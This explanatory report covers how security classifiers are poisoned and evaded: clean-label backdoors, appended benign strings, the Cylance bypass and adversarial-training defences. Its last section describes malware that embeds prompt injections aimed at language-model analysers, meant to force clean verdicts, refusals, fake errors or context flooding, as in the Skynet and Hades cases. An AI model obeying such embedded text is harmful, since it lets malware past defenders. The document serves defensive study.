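# Poisoning and evasion attacks on security classifiers, and auditing their training data

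## How security classifiers are trained and where attackers can reach them

A security classifier is a trained model that labels files, messages or network traffic as malicious or benign. Antivirus programs use such models to decide whether a new file may run. Intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic or computers for signs of attack, may use them to decide which connections should trigger an alarm. A training program, rather than a person, derives each model's rules from large numbers of labeled past examples, so the model's accuracy depends on the quality of those examples.

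Attackers can therefore either disguise a malicious file so that the finished detector lets it pass (an evasion attack) or influence the examples from which the next detector will learn (a poisoning attack). Poisoning is a practical worry in this field because security companies gather much of their training data from the public, and both malware authors and states can contribute to it. This raises the policy question of whether companies should have to trace and audit training data as they trace software components.

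### From a scanning service to a user's computer

A scanning service runs submitted files through many antivirus engines, each of which is one vendor's scanner. A Windows program that no security company has seen before might be uploaded by a worried office worker or by the program's own author. The best-known service is VirusTotal. According to its *How it works*, any user can submit a file, and the service has more than 70 scanners and blocklists for inspecting submissions. The results go to the submitter and to participating vendors, who use them "to improve their own systems". Premium customers may also get the file itself. VirusTotal describes this as its founding bargain, in which the public receives a report and antivirus companies receive new samples. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) puts the flow at more than two million samples a day. Security companies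 call such a stream of suspicious files or indicators a threat feed, and they may train on it.

To train on the program, a vendor needs a label for it, which usually comes from the engines' verdicts. The rule for turning 70 verdicts into one label varies. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a public collection of data on Windows programs, labeled a file malicious if more than 40 engines flagged it and benign if none did. Its successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), labeled a file malicious if it was flagged by at least five engines without known business or data-sharing ties to one another. It labeled a file benign only if a fresh scan at least 30 days after its first submission still found nothing, and it discarded the files in between. The wait helps because engines can miss new malware on its first day, though their verdicts are unreliable in other ways too.

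Next, software turns the program into features, the measured properties that the model takes as input. In Anderson and Roth's example file, these include a size of 33,334 bytes, 41 imported functions, no digital signature, and 170 readable strings of about eight characters each. Names of functions and libraries are not numbers, so a fixed formula (a hash) assigns each name to one of a limited set of slots, such as 1,024 for imported functions. In the first version of EMBER, the result is a row of 2,351 numbers.

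The training program takes many such rows with their labels and adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. EMBER's standard model consists of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about features, and adds the trees' outputs to get a score. The vendor then chooses a threshold above which a score counts as malicious. *Machine Learning*, an introduction from the security company Elastic, gives the example of lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 when missing malware would be far worse than a false alarm.

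A retrained model can be more accurate on average than the old one and still misclassify files that the old one got right. Google Cloud calls these new errors "bad churn". A vendor that checks only overall accuracy before release will not see them.

Finally, the model is used to check files on users' computers. According to Microsoft, Defender first runs lightweight models on the computer, which give a verdict within milliseconds. If they cannot decide, the computer sends a description of the file to heavier models in the cloud, which can request the file itself and run it in an isolated environment. Defender can keep a program from opening until the answer arrives, then release or block it. According to Microsoft's guide to sample submission, computers by default send types of files that rarely hold personal data, such as programs, without asking the user. Outside files therefore also reach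 a vendor through its customers' machines.

### Why vendors depend on strangers' files

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, estimate that a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Legitimate software is harder to collect than malware. It includes programs written for a single company, many versions of every popular application, and the same code built with different compilers. Copyright stops companies from sharing it freely, so Anderson and Roth published features and file fingerprints instead of the files.

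Freely licensed programs are a poor substitute for proprietary ones in training data. In *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, a paper led by researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) warn that a classifier trained only on freely licensed programs has little basis for judging proprietary software, and may misclassify some of the most widely used programs in the world. Labelling files by hand is also impractical, because an experienced analyst can need anything from hours to weeks to examine one in detail.

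Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes how a gap in the training data can mislead a model. If every training file above 10 megabytes happens to be malware, the model will learn to treat large files as malicious, and it will flag large clean files until someone adds examples of them to the training set. The gap in this example is accidental, but poisoning works by the same mechanism, because a model learns whatever regularities its training examples contain, including any that somebody put there on purpose.

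Vendors also have to keep collecting and checking new training data, because malware authors keep changing their files to avoid detection and software companies keep releasing clean programs that look unlike the old ones. In Kaspersky's test of a simple model, the detection rate fell over the months after training. Elastic's *Beware Steep Decline* measured similar decay in the EMBER model to help decide how often the company should retrain its commercial model. Raff and colleagues add that recent data is much more useful than old data against current threats. This is a problem for security because people have had the least time to examine the newest files.

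Corrections also come from outside. In jedikeeper's *False Positive*, a complaint on Elastic's support forum, a staff member reported that the malware team had reviewed the file, judged it benign and then labeled it so, and that the next month's model training would include the new label. Elastic's *Automating the Security Protections rapid response to malware* describes a faster remedy, lists of known good and bad files that the company can change quickly, before the model's next update.

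Outsiders can't easily tell how much unchecked material reaches any particular product. Severi and colleagues describe a typical pipeline, in which companies may mix purchased data with small vetted sets of their own. Elastic's introduction lists public aggregators, corporate partnerships and the company's own sensors as sources. OPSWAT's *Continuous Threat Intelligence Pipeline* describes curated samples from trusted and controlled sources, which would give an attacker much less opportunity if the curation is good.

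### What an outsider can do along the way

Evasion attacks happen after the detector has been trained. The attacker modifies a malicious file so that the detector classifies it as benign, without changing the model itself.

Poisoning happens near the beginning, where files and verdicts enter. Some attacks aim only to make a detector less accurate overall. Others plant a backdoor, a learned association that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern of feature values, such as a combination of harmless details in a program's header. In the version that matters most here, the attacker builds clean programs with that pattern and submits them. The engines detect nothing malicious, a vendor trains on the files, and the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of legitimate software. Later the attacker adds the same pattern to malware.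 The detector behaves normally on files without the pattern, so an ordinary accuracy test reveals little.

This is a clean-label attack, meaning that the attacker does not control the labels given to the planted examples. Severi and colleagues regard it as the realistic case, since an attacker can hardly dictate the verdicts of dozens of independent engines. It has an unpleasant consequence for defenders. The planted programs really are benign and their labels are correct, so rechecking the labels will not expose them. (Their laboratory experiments on EMBER showed that such backdoors can work.)

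How far an attacker gets depends on what the attacker knows and controls. The strongest attacker Severi and colleagues consider knows the features, the model and the training data, and can set feature values almost freely. Weaker ones see only a fifth of the training data, have to practise on a substitute model, or can only query the target and see its outputs. Severi and colleagues dropped the assumption, common in image recognition research, that the attacker runs the training, because security companies mostly train in-house or at least keep control of the software. Commercial secrecy also limits what attackers can learn. Raff and colleagues note that companies tend to share only older or partial detection logic through VirusTotal, so an attacker who tests files there learns only roughly how the current product would respond.

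Changing numbers in a feature table is also very different from changing a real file that must still run. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the table the feature space and the set of actual files the problem space. Converting a file to a row of numbers is easy, but for software the reverse is generally impossible, because different files can yield the same row and some rows match no file at all. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) points out that an attacker who edits only the row may end up describing a program that does not work.

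Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on an attack with real files:

- The attacker must have some way of making the change automatically, such as adding material without removing any.
- The program must keep the behaviour that the attacker needs.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

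Changing one feature can also change others. For example, adding a writable section to a Windows program raises both the number of writable sections and the total number of sections. When Severi and colleagues built a tool to alter real Windows files, they discarded every hashed feature, which left 35 that they could edit directly. They then removed those that depended on several others, leaving 17 of the original 2,351. Experiments that freely change values in the feature table are therefore best read as an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

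### EMBER and the arithmetic of small percentages

Most experiments in this field need a shared dataset, and EMBER has filled that role since the security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, released it in 2018. It covers 1.1 million Windows programs. The training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled files, and the test set has 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) describes a later edition, built from files from 2018, that also has 600,000 labelled training files. Researchers still use this edition, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tests attacks on a classifier trained on it. Anderson and Roth, who created EMBER, called the original "relatively 'easy'", since malware that more than 40 antivirus engines recognise is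 easy to detect.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has planted or altered. In a training set of 600,000 labelled files, a rate of 1% means 6,000 files. If all of them pose as legitimate software, they make up 2% of the benign half. Six thousand files is 0.3% of what VirusTotal receives in a day, which seems manageable for a determined attacker. However, a percentage from an EMBER experiment does not translate directly into the effort needed against a product, because a vendor that trains on 100 million files would have to take in a million planted ones to reach the same 1%.

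A detector produces a false positive when it calls a clean file malicious, and a false negative when it calls a malicious file benign. Before any poisoning, the decision-tree model of Severi and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.12% of clean files and missed 1.67% of malicious ones, or about 1,120 false positives and 1,670 false negatives on EMBER's test set.

False positives are often the more pressing problem for a vendor because clean files are so numerous. Elastic's introduction gives the example of a company with 40,000 computers, each holding about 50,000 programs, for a total of two billion programs to check. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce two million false alarms, and a rate of 0.2% would produce four million. Because many of the programs are copies, wrongly flagging fifty programs that are on every machine would be enough to cause two million false alarms. Kaspersky considers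 even one false positive in a million clean files potentially serious, since a product that acts automatically might delete a driver that the operating system needs.

A rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate adds 10,000 errors across ten million clean files, and customers complain. The same rise is much less conspicuous in the laboratory, where it adds only 100 errors among EMBER's 100,000 clean test files. Poison that noticeably raises false positives is therefore likely to be discovered, so Severi and colleagues track the false positive rate alongside the success of their attacks.

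The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the detector gets wrong, and studies choose those inputs differently. Severi and colleagues start with malware that a clean model detects, add the trigger, and measure how much of it the poisoned model still detects. If it detects 200 files out of 1,000, its accuracy on them is 20% and the attack success rate is 80%. A study that also included malware the clean model missed could report a higher rate for the same attack.

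EMBER2024 is a larger and harder dataset. Joyce and colleagues collected 3,238,315 files over 64 weeks from September 2023, in six formats that include Windows and Linux programs, Android apps and PDF documents. They trained on the 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks and tested on the 606,000 from the last 12. Their basic model caught 94.48% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. A 1% poisoning rate would mean 26,260 poisoned files in the training set.

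The remaining 6,315 files form a "challenge" set of malware that every engine on VirusTotal missed at first. The model's score fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test files to 0.572 on this set. The score combines how much malware a detector finds with how often its alarms are right, and 1 is perfect. Part of the drop reflects how rare malware was in this test, at about 2% of the files. But the model scored 0.899 on malware from families absent from the training data, in a test where under 1% of the files were malware, so the challenge files are also harder to detect. Good results on ordinary test data are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector handles malware that antivirus engines initially missed.

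### Language models beside the older classifiers

Some current products add a language model that reads a file's code and generates a written description of what the program seems to do. VirusTotal's version, Code Insight, runs on Google's Gemini. On 18 October 2025, Quintero and colleagues ran it on 9,981 Apple programs that were new to the service. Code Insight flagged 164 as malicious, while 67 were flagged by at least one of the 70-odd engines. It also helped expose 30 false positives by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. Not all of Code Insight's extra detections were clearly malware, and at least one was a harmless component of a programming tool. VirusTotal presents Code Insight as a complement to the engines.

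Microsoft's *Project Ire* similarly pairs language models with reverse-engineering tools, and will ship inside the Defender organisation as Binary Analyzer. In early tests on Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged as malicious were malicious, and it found 83% of the malware. On harder files, those figures were 89% and about 26%, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that can detect and reverse engineer*. Google made its own threat-analysis agent generally available in February 2026, according to Google's *Release Notes*. In one case Google describes, an ordinary scan produced the verdict before the agent wrote the analysis.

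File size and speed explain much of this division of labour. Among the smallest files in *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a test of language models on Windows programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 78% of the malware, but among the largest it detected 33%. Raff and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents spent 46 minutes on a single sample, while deployed detectors have to judge billions of items a day. The fast classifiers and their training data therefore remain in use. Language models give attackers another entry point, because an attacker can write text into a file for the model to read.

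## Altering malware and traffic to get past a trained detector

Evading a trained detector is a search for a change that brings a malicious file's score below the detector's threshold. Let x be a malicious program, s(x) its score, τ the threshold, and T the set of changes that leave the program working. If s(x) ≥ τ, the attacker wants a change t in T such that

s(t(x)) < τ.

Automated attacks search for changes that minimise the detector's score for the altered file, s(t(x)), often with a limit on how much the file may grow, and stop once the score falls below the detection threshold.

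The threshold affects how hard it is to find a change that gets malware past the detector. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, David Košťál and Martin Jureček use a threshold of 0.871 for the EMBER model, which is meant to keep false positives below 0.1%. An altered file scoring 0.8 would pass. A vendor that needs to keep false alarms rare has to set the threshold high, which makes it easier for altered malware to score below it.

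### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker with full access to a neural network can calculate how a small change to each input value would affect the score, then make the changes that lower it fastest. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) describes two early attacks of this kind on MalConv, a network that takes a file's raw bytes as input. Kolosnjaji and colleagues got 60% of their altered malware past it while changing less than 1% of the bytes. Kreuk and colleagues reached 99% by inserting fewer than 1,000 bytes. The calculation requires a model whose output varies smoothly with its input, which is not true of decision trees. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) notes that attackers on tree-based detectors have to search by trial and error.

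Few attackers have a vendor's model, but they can train a substitute on similar data, find changes that fool it, and hope that the same changes fool the original. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested an attacker with a tenth of the target's training data. In a set of Windows programs, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, and could only increase their values. The attacker used the substitute to compute a single change to apply to all malware. When each feature could move by up to a quarter of its range, 77.7% of the malware passed as benign. This rose to 97.6% at half the range and 100% at three quarters. The experiment changed only the recorded feature values and did not modify the programs themselves.

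The third kind of attacker knows only what the detector returns. This attacker alters a program, submits it, and uses the result to decide what to try next. The search is much easier when the detector returns a score rather than only a verdict, because the score shows whether a failed attempt came closer to evading detection. GAMMA, a widely used attack, inserts material from legitimate programs and uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring versions and recombines them. On 200 malicious programs, it cut the average number of VirusTotal engines raising an alarm from about 47 to about 35, according to figures that Košťál and Jureček cite. MAB-Malware uses only verdicts. It applies changes until the verdict flips, then removes the unnecessary ones.

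### Why harmless additions move the score

All these attacks exploit the difference between what a detector measures and what a computer executes. A Windows program can carry extra bytes after its last section, which Windows ignores when it loads the program but a detector that measures the whole file includes. If an attacker appends 900 kilobytes from legitimate software to a 100-kilobyte malicious program, the processor runs the same instructions as before, but 90% of the bytes the detector measures now come from legitimate software. Adding sections or unused imports works similarly.

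Repacking changes the file more thoroughly. A packer compresses or encrypts the original program and adds a small routine that restores it when the file runs. A detector that examines the file without running it therefore mostly measures the packer's output.

Such additions work because much of what separates malicious from benign samples in training has nothing to do with harm. Kaspersky's model learned to associate large files with malware for the same reason.

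### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network, failed in this way in July 2019. Its maker, by then part of BlackBerry, had promoted the product's machine learning in its marketing. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), from the small Australian security company Skylight Cyber, describes how the company's researchers studied the product's code and model. The engine turned each program into about 7,000 features and gave it a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign).

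Most of the features were hard to change, but many depended only on which strings of readable text appeared in the file. The researchers also found a second mechanism that could override the score for a few dozen families of known programs. They guessed that the vendor, Cylance, had added it to correct mistakes. One of the families was a popular online game, and they reasoned that if Cylance had added an override for the game, the main model might also have learned to favour text from it.

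The researchers appended strings from the game to a modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, and its score rose from −852 to 999. The same addition got all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 past the product. In a larger test, they added the strings more than once, and 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) passed as benign.

Other accounts give different success rates. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* put Skylight's result at over 83% of the 384 files, and reported that Skylight had gone public without giving the vendor a chance to prepare a patch. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, gives Skylight's rate as about 85% and the vendor's, from internal tests, as 50%. The two figures can't be reconciled without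 knowing which files the vendor tested. The CERT Coordination Center thought the difference hardly mattered, because an attacker would need little effort either way and would not have to rewrite the malware.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first confirmed that the technique could bypass the product's anti-malware component. On 21 July, three days after the disclosure, it added that this was "not a universal bypass as reported", but a way past one component in certain circumstances. Taken literally, "universal" was too strong, because 44 of the 384 files were still caught. But the important part of the claim was that the same addition, not tailored to individual files, worked on most of the malware Skylight tried. The vendor's point about other components is weaker than it sounds, because Skylight ran altered programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance and nothing stopped them, although customers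 may have configured their protection differently.

BlackBerry Cylance's fix added tamper checks to its feature extractor, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. It also thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough freedom to evade the model, but it inferred this from work on image recognition and other fields and had not tested the patched product. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The vendor had told Skylight's researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not check this.

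This was a test on a product, and none of these accounts describes a criminal using the technique against a customer. The bias Skylight found had arisen by accident in a model trained to accept a popular program. An attacker who could plant such a bias during training would have a reusable way to evade the detector without having to search for one.

### A collection of 77,943 altered programs

Košťál and Jureček worked at a much larger scale than Skylight, which tested one product with one trick. They ran five automatic attack programs, one of them in two versions, on malware from a public collection and kept at most one altered copy of each original. This left 44,347 files sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type, such as spyware.

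Of the originals that the 2018 EMBER model had detected, 98.35% in the family set and 92.20% in the type set had an altered copy that got past it. EMBER had detected only 18,750 of the 44,607 originals in the family set, so the 98.35% covers fewer than half of them. Košťál and Jureček tried several attacks and chose which copy to keep mainly by its EMBER score. The result therefore describes an attacker with several tools and a copy of the detector, and any single tool would do worse. The study also did not test whether the altered programs still worked. The tools are designed to preserve function, but they sometimes produce broken files, which are useless to an attacker even if they evade detection.

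Stronger detectors resisted the attacks much better. The model released with EMBER2024 recognised 97.6% of the original family set, and the attacks had only limited success against it. On VirusTotal, most of ten leading antivirus products also resisted the attacks, but some other engines were highly vulnerable. VirusTotal's engines may differ from the versions that customers install, so these results are only indirect evidence about the installed products.

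Košťál and Jureček then tested the effect of mislabelling such files as benign in the training data. A new detector trained on the family data missed 26.1% of a held-out group of altered malware. When the mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. The detector's score on ordinary test files, which again combines detections with the reliability of alarms, was 0.996 in both cases, so a vendor checking only that score would not have noticed the problem.

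The jump is probably larger than a vendor would see. The family data covers only 17 malware families with many similar files, and the detector trained on it found just 27.5% of the malware in the type set. In the type set, 72.9% of the altered malware already evaded the clean detector, so evasion had less room to increase. Adding the same altered files with the correct label instead reduced evasion in both sets.

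### Whether ordinary packing would do

Practitioners often object that criminals don't need optimisation because they can run malware through an ordinary packer. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) lists packing and obfuscation separately from changes designed around a particular model, and the two approaches require very different skills.

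Some of the attackers' own results support the objection. Gym-malware, an early attack program that learns by trial and error which changes to make, reduced the median number of engines flagging one set of malware from 54 of 65 to 26. Choosing at random from the same list of changes lowered it to 16. Packing was the most consistently effective change. A later program called AMG learned to get 53.84% of its malware past EMBER but got only 2.31% on average past commercial products, compared with 11.65% for its random version. In both cases, the program had learned the quirks of one detector, which helped little against others. Košťál and Jureček, who collect these figures, found the same pattern in their own tests.

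The main contrary evidence comes from MalwareTotal, a newer attack with reported success rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products, compared with 17.33% and 14.93% for GAMMA. But packing is one of the changes MalwareTotal can make, so its results partly reflect better use of packing in combination with other changes.

The Cylance case is a better argument against the objection. According to Skylight Cyber, packers can make malware undetectable, but they complicate delivery and cause compatibility problems, and getting a program past a particular product used to take time and expertise for each file. The game strings worked on almost any file, and once they had been found, others could use them without any skill. So the objection seems right about an attacker who wants to get past many unfamiliar products at once, but not about one who has time to study a single widely used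 product and then share the result.

### Getting past the drift detector as well

Because malware keeps changing, some systems pair the classifier with a drift detector, a second model that picks out files unlike those in the training data. Analysts examine the most unusual ones by hand. To evade such a system, an attacker has to lower the classifier's malware score without making the file look unusual.

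Yang and colleagues tested this combination. In their Windows data, analysts could inspect the 500 most unusual of the 6,212 files that arrived in a month, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the file stayed out of that 500. Larger changes had worked better against the classifier alone, succeeding up to 100% of the time, but they could make attacks on the combination less successful.

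CADE, one of the study's two drift detectors, represents each file as a point in a space where benign files gather around one centre and malware around another, and it flags files that are far from both. A modest change moves malware towards the benign centre. A large change can move it past the benign files to a point far from both centres, where it still fools the classifier but CADE flags it. Transcendent, the other drift detector, measures how far a file is from the boundary between the two classes. A file far beyond the benign centre is also far from the boundary, so Transcendent may treat it as safely benign. An attacker who does not know which detector the defender uses can't be sure whether to make a large change or a small one.

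Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, gave the attacker full access to the classifier and tried to hide the attack from monitors that watch for shifts in its scores. When the attack made only very small changes to feature values, the monitors registered almost nothing, but only about 3% of the malware passed as benign. That 3% includes any malware the classifier would have missed anyway, so the attack may have caused almost none of it. With a much larger allowance for changes, 72.04% passed, but the measured shift in scores was about five times the shift at a twentieth of that allowance. The version of the attack that best suppressed the shift got only 3.51% through, even with twice that larger allowance. In this experiment, the attacker could evade the classifier or avoid the monitors, but did not do both well. Like those of Yang and colleagues,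 these attacks altered feature values rather than working programs.

### What an attacker can change in network traffic

Intrusion detection systems often work from summaries of each connection, such as the number of packets, their sizes and the gaps between them, rather than from the content, most of which is hidden by encryption. *NOS-Gate* (2026), a design for a detector in a home router, assumes an attacker who can change the timing of packets and, within limits, their size. In one attack described in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Han and colleagues changed the gaps between packets and also inserted new ones, choosing their size so that the resulting features looked harmless.

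Other features are fixed by the protocol, the set of rules that both ends of a connection must follow. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the features of attack traffic towards typical benign values but leaves the protocol unchanged, along with fields such as the type of a domain-name query and the return code of a file transfer. Packet counts must remain whole numbers, and a connection can't retransmit more bytes than it carries. Traffic altered within these limits may still be impossible to send.

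The altered traffic must also still work as an attack. For example, a flood of requests slowed to a normal pace would no longer overwhelm its target. *PLAA* (2026) therefore checks the packet length and timing of altered traffic, and whether its rate still suits the attack. It uses five types of simulated attack and six detectors.

*NetGuise* (2026) shows how much the network can interfere with evasion. It targets the classifiers censors use to identify traffic from the first part of a connection, rather than intrusion detectors, but the attacker's problem is much the same. The experiment covered streaming video, mobile traffic and private-network tunnels, with four classifiers for each, and trained the censor and the evader on separate data from the same network. PANTS-BB, an existing attack that calculates a separate solution for each connection, saw its success rate fall to 58.2% on the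 mobile data, where delays vary widely from packet to packet and disrupt the planned packet timing. Some competing methods fooled the classifier with packet sequences that were not valid traffic.

High success rates on tables of network features therefore need a close look. *A Three-Axis Stress Test* warns that in its own strongest setting, the 15,000 test connections amount to one model decision repeated 15,000 times, so the effective sample size is one. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* notes that attackers who cannot query their target also need to train their attack on traffic resembling the victim's, which an outsider may not have.

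### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the defender alters malware samples, labels them as malware and trains the detector on them. In *Adversarial Challenges and Defenses in ML-driven Cybersecurity Systems*, Montaruli (2025) says one of the field's main problems is the lack of evidence about how well this works in practice. Montaruli also warns that many detectors look robust in standard tests but fail under realistic attacks.

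Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested two attacks on a Windows detector that adapts to new malware each month. The first had full access to the model and changed feature values directly, and it succeeded every time. The second was MalGuise, introduced in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which rewrites real programs by rerouting some of their internal calls, with access only to the detector's score. It succeeded 13% of the time. The gap illustrates how far attacks on feature values can overstate the danger from real files.

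Adversarial training cut the first figure to 3.2% and the second, for MalGuise, to 5.1%, the latter with almost no loss in ordinary malware detection. Li and colleagues lowered the MalGuise figure further, to 3.2%, with a variant that reduced ordinary malware detection by 32–44% and took 76.8 times as much training. Vendors are unlikely to accept that for an improvement of about two percentage points. Training against one attack also gave no protection against the other, so a defender has to guess correctly which attack to train against.

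Long training times are a serious problem for companies that retrain often. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors of Windows malware but left out adversarial training because it was too slow. The fastest published method it cites needed 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 files. EMBER's decision trees train in about four minutes after feature extraction.

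Certified robustness aims for a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that makes 50 copies of a file's features, blanks out a random fifth of the feature groups in each, adds some noise, classifies every copy, and takes the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, a calculation shows that no change below a certain size could have reversed the verdict. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and attackers who pad files can make very large ones.

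Ponte and colleagues tested this by altering 5,000 programs with attacks that ranged from rewriting a small part of the header to inserting megabytes of legitimate content. They gave each detector a robustness score, where 1 means it still catches everything however much the attacker changes. The table compares EMBER's decision trees with a neural network called BBDnn and three certified versions of it. Accuracy is the same combined measure as before, where 1 is perfect, and the times are calculated from the benchmark's speed scores.

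| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary files | Robustness | Approximate time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.14 seconds |
| BBDnn, no certification | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.02 seconds |
| BBDnn, votes on separate chunks | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.01 seconds |
| BBDnn, votes after random deletions | 0.98 | 0.61 | 3 seconds |
| BBDnn, votes after random masking | 0.67 | 0.62 | 2.4 seconds |

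Certification made this network easier to fool. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the voting causes this. After an attacker inserts large amounts of legitimate material, many of the pieces that get a vote contain little else, and they outvote the malicious ones. The certified models even had an easier test, because they faced only files designed to fool other detectors. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. Some weaker networks did gain from certification, but from a very low base, with one rising from 0.01 to 0.19.

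BBDnn's score of 0.79 may overstate its robustness, because the network processes only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file and much of the inserted material lies beyond that point. This limit does not apply to the decision trees, which came first in accuracy, robustness and stability over time. On present evidence, a well-chosen set of features protects better than a certificate, at least against attackers who add material.

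The remaining defence is to use several independent layers, as the CERT Coordination Center recommended after the Cylance bypass. It advised customers to have mail servers, web proxies or network monitors check files too, and developers to keep signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning. This can work because an attack tuned to one detector often fails against others, as AMG's poor results against other detectors show.

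A second layer helps more when it misses different files from the first. If each layer misses one altered program in ten, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the same padding fools both, the second layer doesn't help. False alarms add up either way, so two layers that each wrongly flag 0.1% of clean files may together flag up to 0.2%.

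## Malware that carries text meant to mislead language models

Adding strings from a game to malware got it past Cylance's product because the product's model gave weight to text that had no effect on what the program did. Language models that read suspicious files have a similar but worse weakness, since an attacker can write instructions to the model in the file. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in data that a language model reads, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. An attacker can try this kind of evasion with a sentence or two, without a copy of the detector or a search program.

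### Why a model can take a file for an instruction

A tool that uses a language model to examine malware typically extracts the readable text from a file, or reconstructs an approximation of its source code, and sends this to the model with a request to judge the file. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a review for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) explains that the model may follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction, because it receives the file's contents together with the analyst's question.

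A security executive interviewed in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* compares this flaw to an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, but a language model takes in everything as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the file begins and ends and train the model to ignore instructions between the marks, but the marks are part of the same text. According to *GuardBreaker* (2026), a post by the Slovak security company ESET, today's models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

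The added text doesn't interfere with the malware. Attackers can put it in a script's comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips, or among the stored text in a compiled program.

### Four aims

The attacker's most direct aim is to get the model to classify the malware as benign. The attacker embeds a claim that the file is harmless, or an instruction to report that it is. This works only if the model gives the text more weight than the code.

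Other texts are meant to provoke a refusal, which does not require convincing the model of anything about the file. AI companies train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with biological or nuclear weapons. An attacker can put such a request in the file ahead of the malicious code, hoping that the model will decline and stop reading.

An attacker can also try to make the analysis appear to have failed by including text that imitates a tool's error messages. The model may then treat its session as broken and give up or return a partial result. Models that work as agents are the natural target because they rely on messages from their tools to choose each step.

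The remaining aim is to fill the model's input limit, the amount of text it can take in at once. ESET mentions a JavaScript package that repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious part began. If a tool cuts the file off at the limit, the model never receives the malicious part and may judge the file by the repeated phrase.

If the language model refuses or abandons the analysis, the tool has no verdict, which helps the attacker only if the surrounding software lets the file through anyway. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) warns that any scanner that treats a refusal as a clean result has this weakness.

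### From an unfinished prototype to an attack in Ukraine

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program, named Skynet by its author, to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes instructions in the program for any model reading the code to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. The program seemed half finished, since it prepared resources that it never used and displayed the collected files on the screen instead of sending them to anyone.

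Check Point did not attribute Skynet to anyone and could only guess at the malware author's motive. It reported no victims and no product that the text misled. Its test covered one clumsy text and two models that newer ones have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about whether a better text would mislead a model.

A year later, the Hades packages targeted real software developers. Hades is part of a campaign that spreads password-stealing code through PyPI and npm, public libraries from which programmers install Python and JavaScript packages. According to Zscaler, the security company Socket detected 37 malicious package files belonging to 19 Python packages on 8 June 2026. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* adds 23 package versions and puts the wider campaign at 471. The main JavaScript file began with a long comment containing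 fake system instructions and material likely to make a language model refuse, followed by the malicious code.

Accounts of the comment's purpose differ. Socket mainly describes it as an attempt to make the model refuse, though it also mentions confusion and premature classification. StepSecurity, another security company, whose analysis Zscaler quotes, says the comment contains an order to classify the package as clean. These aims conflict, because a model that refuses will not return a clean verdict. Perhaps the attackers would have accepted either result, or the companies examined different versions.

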